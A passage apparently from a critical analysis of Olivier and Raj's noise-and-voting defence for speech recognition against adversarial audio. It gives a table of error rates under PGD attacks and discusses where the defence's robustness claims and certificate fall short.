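| Noise in training only, 0.01 | 12% | 50% | 82% | 100% | 19 dB |
| Noise in training and use, 0.01 | 11% | 30% | 57% | 100% | 14 dB |
| The same with voting | 9% | 31% | 59% | 100% | 14 dB |
| Noise in training and use with voting, 0.02 | 14% | 34% | 60% | 100% | 8 dB |
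| Noise, filter and voting, 0.02 | 36% | 40% | 56% | 83% | 5 dB |

Olivier and Raj's conclusion that their defence withstands all attacks that use inaudible noise fits their targeted results but not their untargeted ones. In the targeted attacks, the attacker needed audible noise, at an SNR of 14 dB or lower, to get close to the chosen sentence. But untargeted PGD at 35 dB raised the error rate of the system with 0.01 noise and voting from 9% to 31%, and by their own later rule of thumb people can barely hear noise at that level. The defence halves the damage at 35 dB.

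Most of the protection comes from the noise. Voting improves transcripts of clean speech, but under PGD it changes the error rate by only a few points in either direction.

The system with the filter had the lowest error rate under the loudest attack in the table, although it was by far the worst on clean speech. The filter may remove some of the perturbation, but the attack had to approximate the filter's gradient with the straight-through estimator, and a poor approximation would also weaken the attack. An attack with a more accurate gradient, or one that uses no gradients, could help distinguish between these explanations.

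For speech at the example's level, a certificate with $\sigma = 0.01$ and 10,000 copies could reach about 53 dB at best. Olivier and Raj's PGD tests start at 35 dB, where the attack already does considerable damage. Neither the proof nor the tests show how their system behaves between 35 and 53 dB.
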